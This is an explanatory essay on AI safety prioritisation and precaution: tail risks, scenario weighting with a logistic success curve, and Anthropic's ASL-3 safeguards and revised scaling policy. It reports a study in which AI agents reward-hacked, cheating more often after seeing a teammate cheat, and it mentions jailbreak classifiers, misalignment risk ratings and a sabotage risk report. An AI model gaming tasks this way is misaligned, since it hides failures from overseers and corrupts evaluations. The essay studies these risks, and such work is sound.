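Navaie argues that average performance is the wrong measure of safety when losses have a long tail, meaning a few rare failures do much more harm than all the rest. Suppose agent A fails on one task in 100, costing $10 each time, and agent B fails on one in a million, costing $1 million each time. The expected loss per task is 10 cents for A and $1 for B. In a test of 1,000 tasks, A will fail about ten times, while B has a 99.9 percent chance of not failing at all, so B will almost certainly look better even though its expected loss is ten times as high.

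Unlike the expected value that Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended, a test average has this fault because it includes only the failures that occurred during the test. Replacing the average with a worst-case assumption would correct the ranking, but so would a better estimate of the rare failure.

Testing alone may never supply that estimate. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that B fails less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million runs without a failure. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing that by testing would take three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years, so they also have to rely on arguments about the design.

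For AI, Navaie keeps only the principle that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. He doesn't propose the same target, because it would require accident records and a complete list of possible failures, and nobody has either. He also wants researchers to examine every safety claim as though it were false. This is a sensible working assumption, and a reviewer can adopt it while believing the claim is probably true.

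His rule for catastrophic failures is harder to apply. He would presume that any nonzero chance of such a failure is unacceptable until researchers have analysed it exhaustively, yet he accepts that no finite set of tests can show a general-purpose AI to be completely safe. Deciding how much analysis is enough still requires at least a rough idea of the remaining risk and the downsides of waiting.

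Failure rates can also rise when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so if the teammate's cheat was accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

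If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1 percent chance of cheating, a company could expect about ten cheats and would almost never see 100. If cheating spreads among the agents, they might all behave well on most days, but hundreds might cheat on a bad one. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this risk. Assuming the agents' failures will coincide is pessimistic, but Vaid's results make it a better starting point than assuming they are independent.

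One of the eight principles in Navaie's proposed code would require at least one independent and hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed their limitations in some depth but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about attacks on models or robustness. He assessed the papers alone, and ten are too few to describe a whole field, but he calculates that the true share with an independent check is unlikely to be above about 28 percent.

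## Should research effort go to the bad scenarios or the likely ones?

Research may make little difference in the most likely future, if that future needs little help, or in the worst one, if it is beyond help. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris suggests aiming at the futures where one more step of progress would raise the chance of success the most. He assumes that this chance follows an S-shaped logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

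### The logistic success curve

Let x be the progress that researchers make before very capable AI arrives, and let d be the middle estimate of how much they need. The chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − d))).

If x equals d, P is 50 percent. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal e^(x − d), so each unit of progress multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The slope of the curve, which is the gain in P per unit of progress, is P(1 − P).

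| Chance of success now | P(1 − P) | Gain from a tenth of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 10 or 90 percent | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 1 or 99 percent | 0.01 | 0.1 points |

Researchers succeed if they make enough progress to solve the problem, but nobody knows exactly how much is enough. An extra step turns failure into success only if the amount needed lies between their old total and their new one. This is unlikely when the chance of success is 1 percent, because the amount needed is probably far more than one step away, and when it is 99 percent, because they have probably done enough already.

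### An optimist and a pessimist choose the same scenario

An optimistic researcher thinks there is a 60 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 30 percent chance that it is of medium difficulty and a 10 percent chance that it is hard. She puts the field's chance of success at 95 percent in the easy world, 50 percent in the medium one and 2 percent in the hard one. She calculates the value of a little progress in each world by multiplying that world's probability by P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success there. A pessimistic colleague agrees about the chances of success, but thinks the hard world has a probability of 60 percent and the easy one 10 percent.

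| World | Chance of success | Optimist's probability | Optimist's weight | Pessimist's probability | Pessimist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.029 | 10 percent | 0.005 |
| Medium | 50 percent | 30 percent | 0.075 | 30 percent | 0.075 |
| Hard | 2 percent | 10 percent | 0.002 | 60 percent | 0.012 |

The optimist puts the overall probability of success at 72 percent, and the pessimist puts it at 26 percent. Both should work on the medium world, even though the optimist thinks a better world is more likely and the pessimist thinks a worse one is.

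The weights show where the next bit of effort should go, not how to split a whole budget. If every project helps in only one world, the optimist should keep choosing projects for the medium world until the chance of success there reaches about 89 percent, when its weight falls to that of the easy world. The hard world accounts for more than a third of her total chance of failure, but it has the lowest weight because a little progress there barely raises the chance of success.

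Shlegeris puts this in terms of P(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In 2021 many prominent alignment researchers put theirs well below 50 percent, and he thought this was basically why they often worked on scenarios they considered surprisingly bad. By this argument, people whose P(doom) is above 50 percent should work on scenarios that are better than they expect, rather than even worse ones.

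### When are small improvements worthless?

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same curve to argue that some projects are not worth helping. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor asks a security expert to advise a start-up building drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The founder plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. The investor says that raising the chance of a secure system from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable.

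The expert replies that advice multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. She thinks the odds against Topaz are a million to one. Some tactful tips might make his odds five times as good, but they would still be 200,000 to one against, a chance that rounds to 0.0 percent. She would gladly help a project with a 15 percent chance, because the same fivefold improvement would raise it to 47 percent.

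Her refusal depends much more on the million-to-one odds she gives Topaz than on the shape of the curve. She has never met him and bases those odds on what the investor says about his attitude. If she had given him a 1 percent chance, the same tips would have raised it to nearly 5 percent, which might well have been worth an afternoon.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of a new version of Anthropic's safety policy in 2026, hopes to reduce risk through many incremental improvements. He does not think AI companies are in Topaz's position, and he rejects the idea that they will almost certainly face disaster unless they adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for.

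Whether that can work depends on how likely each separate danger is. Suppose AI poses 20 independent dangers, each of which would be catastrophic. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 82 percent, and removing one danger raises it to 83 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of avoiding them all is about one in a million, and removing one raises it to about two in a million. A team would have to remove 17 of the 20 to raise the chance to one in eight. Karnofsky's approach makes sense in the first case and the expert's pessimism makes sense in the second, although the chances multiply in both.

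### Other ways that effort could pay off

Nobody has measured how the chance of success responds to alignment research, and the logistic curve is only one possibility. Effort might instead remove the same number of percentage points of risk in every world, or the same fraction of whatever risk remains, and the optimist's weights would then be quite different. The units differ between the rows, so values can only be compared within a row.

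| What a unit of effort does | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves along the logistic curve | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Removes a fixed number of percentage points | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.098 |

If each unit of research removes the same amount of risk, the likeliest world ranks first, at least until researchers have removed its 5 points of risk. If each unit removes a fixed fraction of the risk instead, the hard world rises from last place to a fairly close second. The medium world ranks first or second in every row, so the case for working on it is more robust than the case for ignoring the hard world.

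The ranking also depends on how many worlds a project helps in. On the logistic curve, a project that gives the same push in all three worlds is worth 0.029 + 0.075 + 0.002, or about 0.105. To match it, a project that helps only in the medium world must give a push 1.4 times as large, and one that helps only in the hard world must give a push more than 50 times as large.

That comparison assumes that alignment progress is the only way to help. In the hard world, people might instead avoid disaster by not building the AI. If a campaign had a 5 percent chance of stopping development in that world, it would cut the overall chance of disaster by about half a percentage point, by the optimist's estimate. That is 25 times the gain from a tenth of a unit of alignment research aimed at the hard world.

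### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities similarly. In its optimistic scenarios, methods that existed in 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

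The company planned different work for each scenario. In an optimistic scenario it might turn to misuse and social disruption, since those would be the main dangers left. In an intermediate one it would look for safe training methods and spread them. In a pessimistic one it would collect evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous development. It gave no probabilities, but it expected research to make the most difference in intermediate scenarios, which agrees with the logistic argument.

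Anthropic wanted a portfolio of research that covered three scenarios instead of betting on one. Better tests of whether a model is safe would be useful in all three. They could show that a safe system is safe, catch a dangerous one in time to fix it, or convince governments that nobody knows how to fix it.

It also said that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Someone can follow this rule while thinking such a scenario unlikely. That evidence is hard to get because a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If good behaviour by today's models is 90 percent likely in an optimistic scenario and 80 percent likely in a pessimistic one, observing it should raise the odds of the optimistic scenario by only an eighth.

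The intermediate scenarios are also where a company that builds advanced AI to make it safe is most useful to the world. That gives outsiders a good reason to ask what probabilities Anthropic assigns to the scenarios, though it doesn't show that Anthropic judged them wrongly.

### Should researchers plan for AI to arrive soon?

Scenarios also differ in how much time is left before very capable AI arrives. A researcher who thinks it will probably take 15 years might still do more good by preparing for it to take three, because far fewer people will have worked on the problem if it arrives that soon.

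Suppose that 600 people work on technical AI safety now and that their number grows by 20 percent a year. They will do about 2,200 person-years of work in three years and about 43,000 in 15. Suppose also that progress depends on the logarithm of total work, so that each 1 percent of extra work helps equally. One more person-year is then worth about 20 times as much if AI arrives in three years as it is if AI arrives in 15. If the early date has a 20 percent chance and the later one an 80 percent chance, preparing for the early date is still about five times as valuable.

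This leaves out how hopeless the early scenario might be. If the chance of success, P, is 50 percent with 15 years to prepare and 2 percent with three, P(1 − P) is 0.25 for the late date and 0.02 for the early one. Work on the late date is then about two and a half times as valuable. With these numbers, the early date deserves priority only if its chance of success is above about 5 percent. A researcher who works on early arrival because time would be short therefore has to check that success would not be nearly impossible for the same reason.

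### Mistaking the chosen scenario for the expected one

After years of work on one scenario, people can start to treat it as their forecast. If the optimist did this with the medium world, her estimate of success would fall from 72 to 50 percent without any new evidence. She might then apply the marginal argument again and look for worlds worse than she *now* expects, which would take her towards the hard world, where her work does the least good by her original estimates. Outsiders can make a similar mistake about the whole field, because optimists who choose to study bad scenarios will write papers about a more dangerous world than the one they expect.

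Shlegeris suggests that when someone calls a researcher's scenario far-fetched, she can agree and say that she works on it because she can make the biggest difference there. Saying this aloud also reminds her that she believes the scenario is far-fetched.

Pessimists are more tempted to assume that things will go well. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was very likely doomed, and suggested that people try to improve the log odds of survival even while the probability stayed close to zero. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrowed another way to think about long odds from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her, called her outs, and plays as if she will draw one.

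On the logistic curve, working on an unlikely but more hopeful world can be the right choice. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the chance of success is one in a million, and gives the other 1 percent to a world where it is one half. The weight of the hopeful world is 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025, which is about 2,500 times the weight of the other. She should work on the hopeful world as long as she keeps believing that its probability is 1 percent.

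The essay warns against planning around "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that people adopt because they make a favourite plan look good. According to the essay, it is reasonable to work on something that any successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan will probably not come together in time, and people who know of no outs should spend their time looking for some.

Several readers thought the comparison with a card game was dangerous. A *Magic* player can often work out which draws would still win her the game, but nobody can list every way that humanity might avoid a catastrophe. One possibility is that the situation is less desperate than it looks, and a gamble could ruin that chance. For example, a drastic plan might have a 5 percent chance of success. If there is a 20 percent chance that the planner is too pessimistic, and ordinary careful work would succeed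 half the time in that case, careful work has a 10 percent chance. The planner should take the drastic plan only if it doesn't undermine the careful work.

Another reader objected that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent ones, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, has a plan that fits only one world in a thousand. The reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. The reader also expected that a hundred people acting on their own convenient assumptions, without shared leadership, would often work against each other.

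Choosing between scenarios by the logarithm of the odds of success can also be misleading. Within a single world, ranking projects by log odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability of success. But an improvement from one in a million to five in a million is as large on this scale as one from 15 to 47 percent, so a person who averaged log odds across worlds would treat progress in a hopeless world as equal to progress in a promising one.

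### Peak and trough defence against pandemics

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in *Peak defense vs trough defense in biosecurity*. Trough defence improves protection where it is weakest, and peak defence improves the best protection available. Someone who cares most about human survival might focus on ensuring that scientists can develop a vaccine at all, and give less priority to faster approval and wider distribution, even though these save many lives in ordinary pandemics.

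A calculation shows why the goal matters. Imagine ten isolated communities, each with an independent 10 percent chance of surviving a terrible pandemic. The chance that all ten die is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. Planners could raise every community's chance to 18 percent, or they could raise one community's chance to 90 percent and leave the rest alone. Either way, an average of 1.8 communities would survive. But the chance that all ten die is 14 percent if planners spread the protection out and 4 percent if they concentrate it.

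One reader of the essay replied that good reusable respirators had existed for decades and that the hard part was persuading governments and individuals to stock them. If that is right, distribution can be the bottleneck even in the worst case, because the best available protection is of little use to people who don't have it.

Snyder-Beattie said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at about 1 to 3 percent within a lifetime. He thought fewer than 100 people worked full time on strategies that would cover such a case. He argued for joining them because the problem was neglected and tractable as well as large, and he accepted that AI might well be the greater threat.

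In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie sets out a backup plan in case prevention fails: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical treatment. Yet most of his programme's money went to prevention, which he calls Plan A. One reason may be the case of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might not recognize. He had put the chance that they would cause human extinction at 1 to 2 percent. After most scientists in the area agreed that nobody should make them, he lowered it to perhaps 0.25 percent. These are one man's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, persuading a small group of scientists removed most of the risk.

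### Ranking by severity

Some researchers use "worst case" to mean the most terrible outcome, however hard or easy alignment is. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* is about preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. This might happen if an AI created suffering as a means to some other goal, or if powerful AI systems threatened each other and carried out the threats. Even an AI that people controlled could be involved, so solving alignment might not be enough to prevent it.

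The logistic argument treats all failures as equally bad and compares projects only by how much they can lower the probability of failure. Ranking failures by severity also requires a value judgment. If one project lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point and another lowers the chance of vast suffering by 0.01 points, the second is better only for someone who considers vast suffering more than 100 times as bad as extinction. That person need not think vast suffering is any more likely.

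The essay also gives two practical reasons. Preventing a few particular outcomes may be easier than getting an AI to share human values in full, although any reliable guarantee about advanced AI might be equally hard. The work is also likely to stay neglected, because companies have a commercial reason to make AI do what its users want, but nobody earns much by guarding against outcomes this remote.

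According to the essay, it would also be a striking coincidence if ordinary alignment research were the best way to prevent vast suffering. One commenter pointed out that such coincidences are common in computer science, where the same search algorithm can solve unrelated problems. Another thought that alignment research and work to prevent suffering overlapped only partly, and favoured research on bargaining and threats because it seemed much more likely to reduce suffering than other alignment topics.

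### How the field divides its people and money

Figures on AI safety research usually group it by topic, which makes it hard to see how much effort goes to each kind of scenario. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind teams for risk assessment, mitigations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Anthropic roughly matched topics to scenarios when it called interpretability its best bet in "medium-hard" scenarios and said it could make a lot of incremental progress in "medium-easy" ones by refining existing training methods.

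A September 2025 count found about 600 people working full time on technical research at AI safety organisations and 500 on policy and other work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. About 120 of the technical researchers were at organisations that mainly did interpretability, and about 100 were at organisations that mainly tested models for dangerous behaviour. Eight were at groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents. The count gave each organisation a single topic and missed many researchers in universities and in China, but it would have to have missed far more people in agent foundations than in the other two areas to close the gap.

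*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces the change over time using 323 recorded events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Philosophy, strategy and basic theory fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety research rose to about 60 percent. The 67 percent figure comes from only nine events, and the later years have fuller records, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

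Funding was distributed differently. Of about $764 million in itemized grants, $326 million went to building up the field, for example through fellowships and funds. Grants for governance research grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. Interpretability received only about $1 million in recorded grants but had about 37 times as many papers as expected for that amount, probably partly because AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers, whose salaries aren't recorded as grants.

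The move from theory to experiments roughly fits the logistic argument, if you think theory helps mainly in hard worlds. But many funders choose research for other reasons. Government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Investors who want a return will favour work that customers will soon pay for, regardless of which worlds it helps in.

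## What happened when AI companies acted because they could not rule out danger?

A researcher can choose which scenario to work on, but a company with a finished AI model has to decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards, even if nobody knows how dangerous it is. Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and released it under stronger safeguards without having found that the model needed them. The safeguards were a light enough burden to be worth using even if the chance of danger was small. Anthropic's policy applied similar reasoning to a pause in building AI, a much more burdensome precaution, and the reasoning worked badly in that case.

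### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed with similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the policy institute GovAI. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has to use stronger safeguards.

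A model reached one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then had to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It also had to apply them if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to treat a model near the threshold as dangerous until it had shown otherwise, even if nobody believed that the model was dangerous.

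A rule like this suits the available tests, because it is easier to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. If a model can't answer basic questions about a weapon, it won't be much help in making one. But answering them all doesn't show that it would be much use to a beginner in a laboratory.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that every dangerous model passes a written test, and that half of the harmless ones pass too. A model that fails is certainly harmless. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

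0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5),

or about 18 percent. If newer models know so much that 90 percent of the harmless ones pass, passing raises the chance only from 10 to 11 percent, and the test has almost stopped being informative.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers got the best out of the model. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought these omissions were unlikely to have made it seriously underestimate its models' abilities.

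### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards. But the model had improved on some of the relevant tests, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to put the safeguards on its next top model whether or not it had found that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to improve them through use.

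Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it activated them as a precaution. It did not do so for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, which had improved less and did not come near the threshold.

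The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It did not try to block single facts that people could easily find elsewhere, because its advisers thought the danger came from long, repeated help with a difficult process.

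Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For example, it began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte could leave each hour, a thief would need nearly six weeks to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. (These figures are invented.)

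The company said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This made excessive caution easy to correct, but nobody could have undone the harm if the model had helped someone make a weapon.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Two companies with different tests had run into the same uncertainty within about three months, which suggests that it came largely from the state of the science and less from how cautious either company was.

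### What did the classifiers cost?

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" without giving a figure, but its researchers had published some figures. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested a version that cut the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the company described a design that needed less computing.

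| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05 percent |
| Extra computing | 23.7 percent | About 1 percent |

These results are for research systems, so the classifiers on Opus 4 may have refused more or fewer requests. The first version would have refused an extra 3,800 requests per million, and the second refuses about 500.

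Nearly all of those refusals are probably mistakes. If ten of ten million requests came from people trying to make a weapon, and the classifiers caught all ten, those would be only one in 500 of the 5,000 refusals. The classifiers can still be worth having. Suppose they cost $100 million a year in computing and annoyed customers, and could prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm. They would be worth the expense if the yearly chance of that disaster were above 1 in 10,000. A company that can't rule out the danger can reasonably think the chance is higher than that, so it can justify the expense without exaggerating.

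The demand on Anthropic's staff time was a larger burden, and harder to measure. According to Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work on the policy, engineers had to build the classifiers into every product and keep them working as the products and classifiers changed. Others handled complaints about false positives, decided which customers should be exempt, and made sure that partners who sold access to Claude ran the same checks. Many of these employees had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

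Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy. Everyone knew the company had publicly set itself this goal, and one senior official had to follow every decision that affected it. Writing a public report on the safeguards also helped, because when somebody later proposed weakening one, a colleague would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. But Karnofsky is unsure whether this goal deserved so much of the company's energy.

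He is more doubtful about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which he considers good, and to concentrate on protecting the model weights, which he considers both good and bad. He worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop a skilled colleague with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met even without its limits on outgoing data.

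He thought the goals that worked best were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had based its goals on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them, and resistance to jailbreaks happened to be achievable.

### Nine months in the grey zone

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic still did not know whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a great deal of work, including a randomized trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. He calls this the grey zone.

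Active Site, a research group, published a careful trial of this kind the same month, but its results left the question open. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

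The group with AI nevertheless did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made these novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 times. So few people finished the core tasks that even a large effect on the final result would have been hard to detect. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and companies had released stronger models by the time the results appeared.

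Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They recognized that a cautious company might stop while its rivals carried on, so METR suggested an escape clause. A company that had tried everything else could continue if it openly declared that its work was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate. Karnofsky now thinks they imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to convince the world of the danger. In the grey zone, a company can no longer make a good case that its model is safe, but it can't yet make one that would alarm anyone else.

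### When is a pause worth its cost?

The same uncertainty that justified the classifiers may not justify a pause. In an example with invented numbers, the harm is 100, the burden of a long pause is 5, the burden of the classifiers is 0.1, and a pause by one company alone removes only a tenth of the danger.

| Precaution | Share of the danger removed | Pays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
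| Classifiers | All | 0.1 percent |
| Every company pauses | All | 5 percent |
| One company pauses, with a one in five chance that all the others follow | 28 percent | 18 percent |
| One company pauses and nobody follows | 10 percent | 50 percent |

If the evidence allows any probability from 1 to 30 percent, the classifiers are worth having throughout that range, and a pause that nobody follows is never worth it. The two cases in between depend on the true probability, which the tests could not show.

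Much of the disagreement about pausing concerns the third row. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped on such weak evidence would look deluded, and that people would treat its warning as a false alarm. Rivals close behind would see an opportunity and might find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading company is the most credible one to propose ending the race, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over regulation. He thinks a company could be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

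Karnofsky's critics reply that political will depends partly on the companies. A developer that gave up revenue would give evidence that it took the danger seriously, and governments might then take it more seriously too. The critics can also question the size of the loss, because when a company pauses, its rivals serve many of its customers, and the world loses less than the company does. If the loss to the world were 1 instead of 5, a pause that nobody followed would be worthwhile at 10 percent, well inside the range. Karnofsky says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks heavy costs for little safety would provoke a backlash against safety policies in general.

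### Pressure on the risk assessment

Anthropic's next thresholds would have brought requirements that were much harder to meet, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. The company would then have had to protect its weights from thieves backed by governments, and perhaps make its models equally hard for such groups to misuse. A study by the research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of security it described was not yet possible. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

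Everyone who assessed the models knew this. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough, but he does not think the company made an unreasonable call.

Such pressure can do damage without anyone lying. Suppose that a disaster requires five things to go wrong, and that an honest assessor would give each a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The chance of disaster is then 0.7^5, or 17 percent. If she leans towards optimism each time and says 60 percent, the total falls to 8 percent. Under a policy that requires a pause above 10 percent, five small and defensible judgments would have prevented the pause. The cautious assumptions that American regulators stacked in their cancer estimates compounded in the same way, but pushed the estimates up.

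In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. As with ASL-3, it could take the precaution without first settling what the model could do. This was possible because the precaution was a document; for a long pause, the company would have had to rely on the subjective judgment.

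### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after that decision, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one stopped while the others went on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

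| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The company implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| Security against thieves backed by governments | A requirement at a higher threshold | A recommendation to the industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Safety goals | Whatever would keep risk low | A public list of "ambitious but achievable" goals, which are not binding |
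| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |

The old promise had always had an exception. In the first version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had given itself a similar freedom in April 2025. In version 3.1, Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

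Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They preferred the third option because they had already doubted that the company would pause. They also valued the new reports, since no other leading company explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead with a model.

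They worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract much less attention than a pause, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They were also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. If the company really believes that only collective action can work, they added, it should campaign harder for regulation.

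People who had relied on the old promise were angrier. One critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against future temptation, and that he should hold them to it. He argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Another critic said that some people had based career decisions on the policy. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but said he had seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of it.

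Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had let people think the promise was binding, so some may now doubt that it will keep its new commitments. They understand this scepticism but largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change. They think rebuilding trust depends on whether the company follows through on the new policy.

### The risk reports

Karnofsky expected that people would find it easier to be honest in a risk report if a bad rating no longer forced the company to stop. In the first report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside organization METR, concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic still had some reasons to be optimistic, even though a bad rating would no longer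 force it to stop.

In the second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It said that the evidence might still support "very low", and that it made the change mainly because it was less certain after incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because its models had reached the top of the best tests.

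The company also disclosed that the biological weapons classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first released a model with them, until April 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that there were 133 million of these conversations. The decision to use the safeguard had been sound, but for eleven months nobody noticed that part of it was off. Anyone who calculates that a filter will stop nearly all of the harm has to check now and then that it is running.

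Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes Anthropic, had been sceptical of the risk reports. He says in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was wrong, because the company revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's expectation. A company that had to stop when its rating rose would have had a strong reason to leave the rating at "very low", and the evidence could arguably have justified that. Critics of the new policy can point out that the higher rating did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

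### The delay of November 2026

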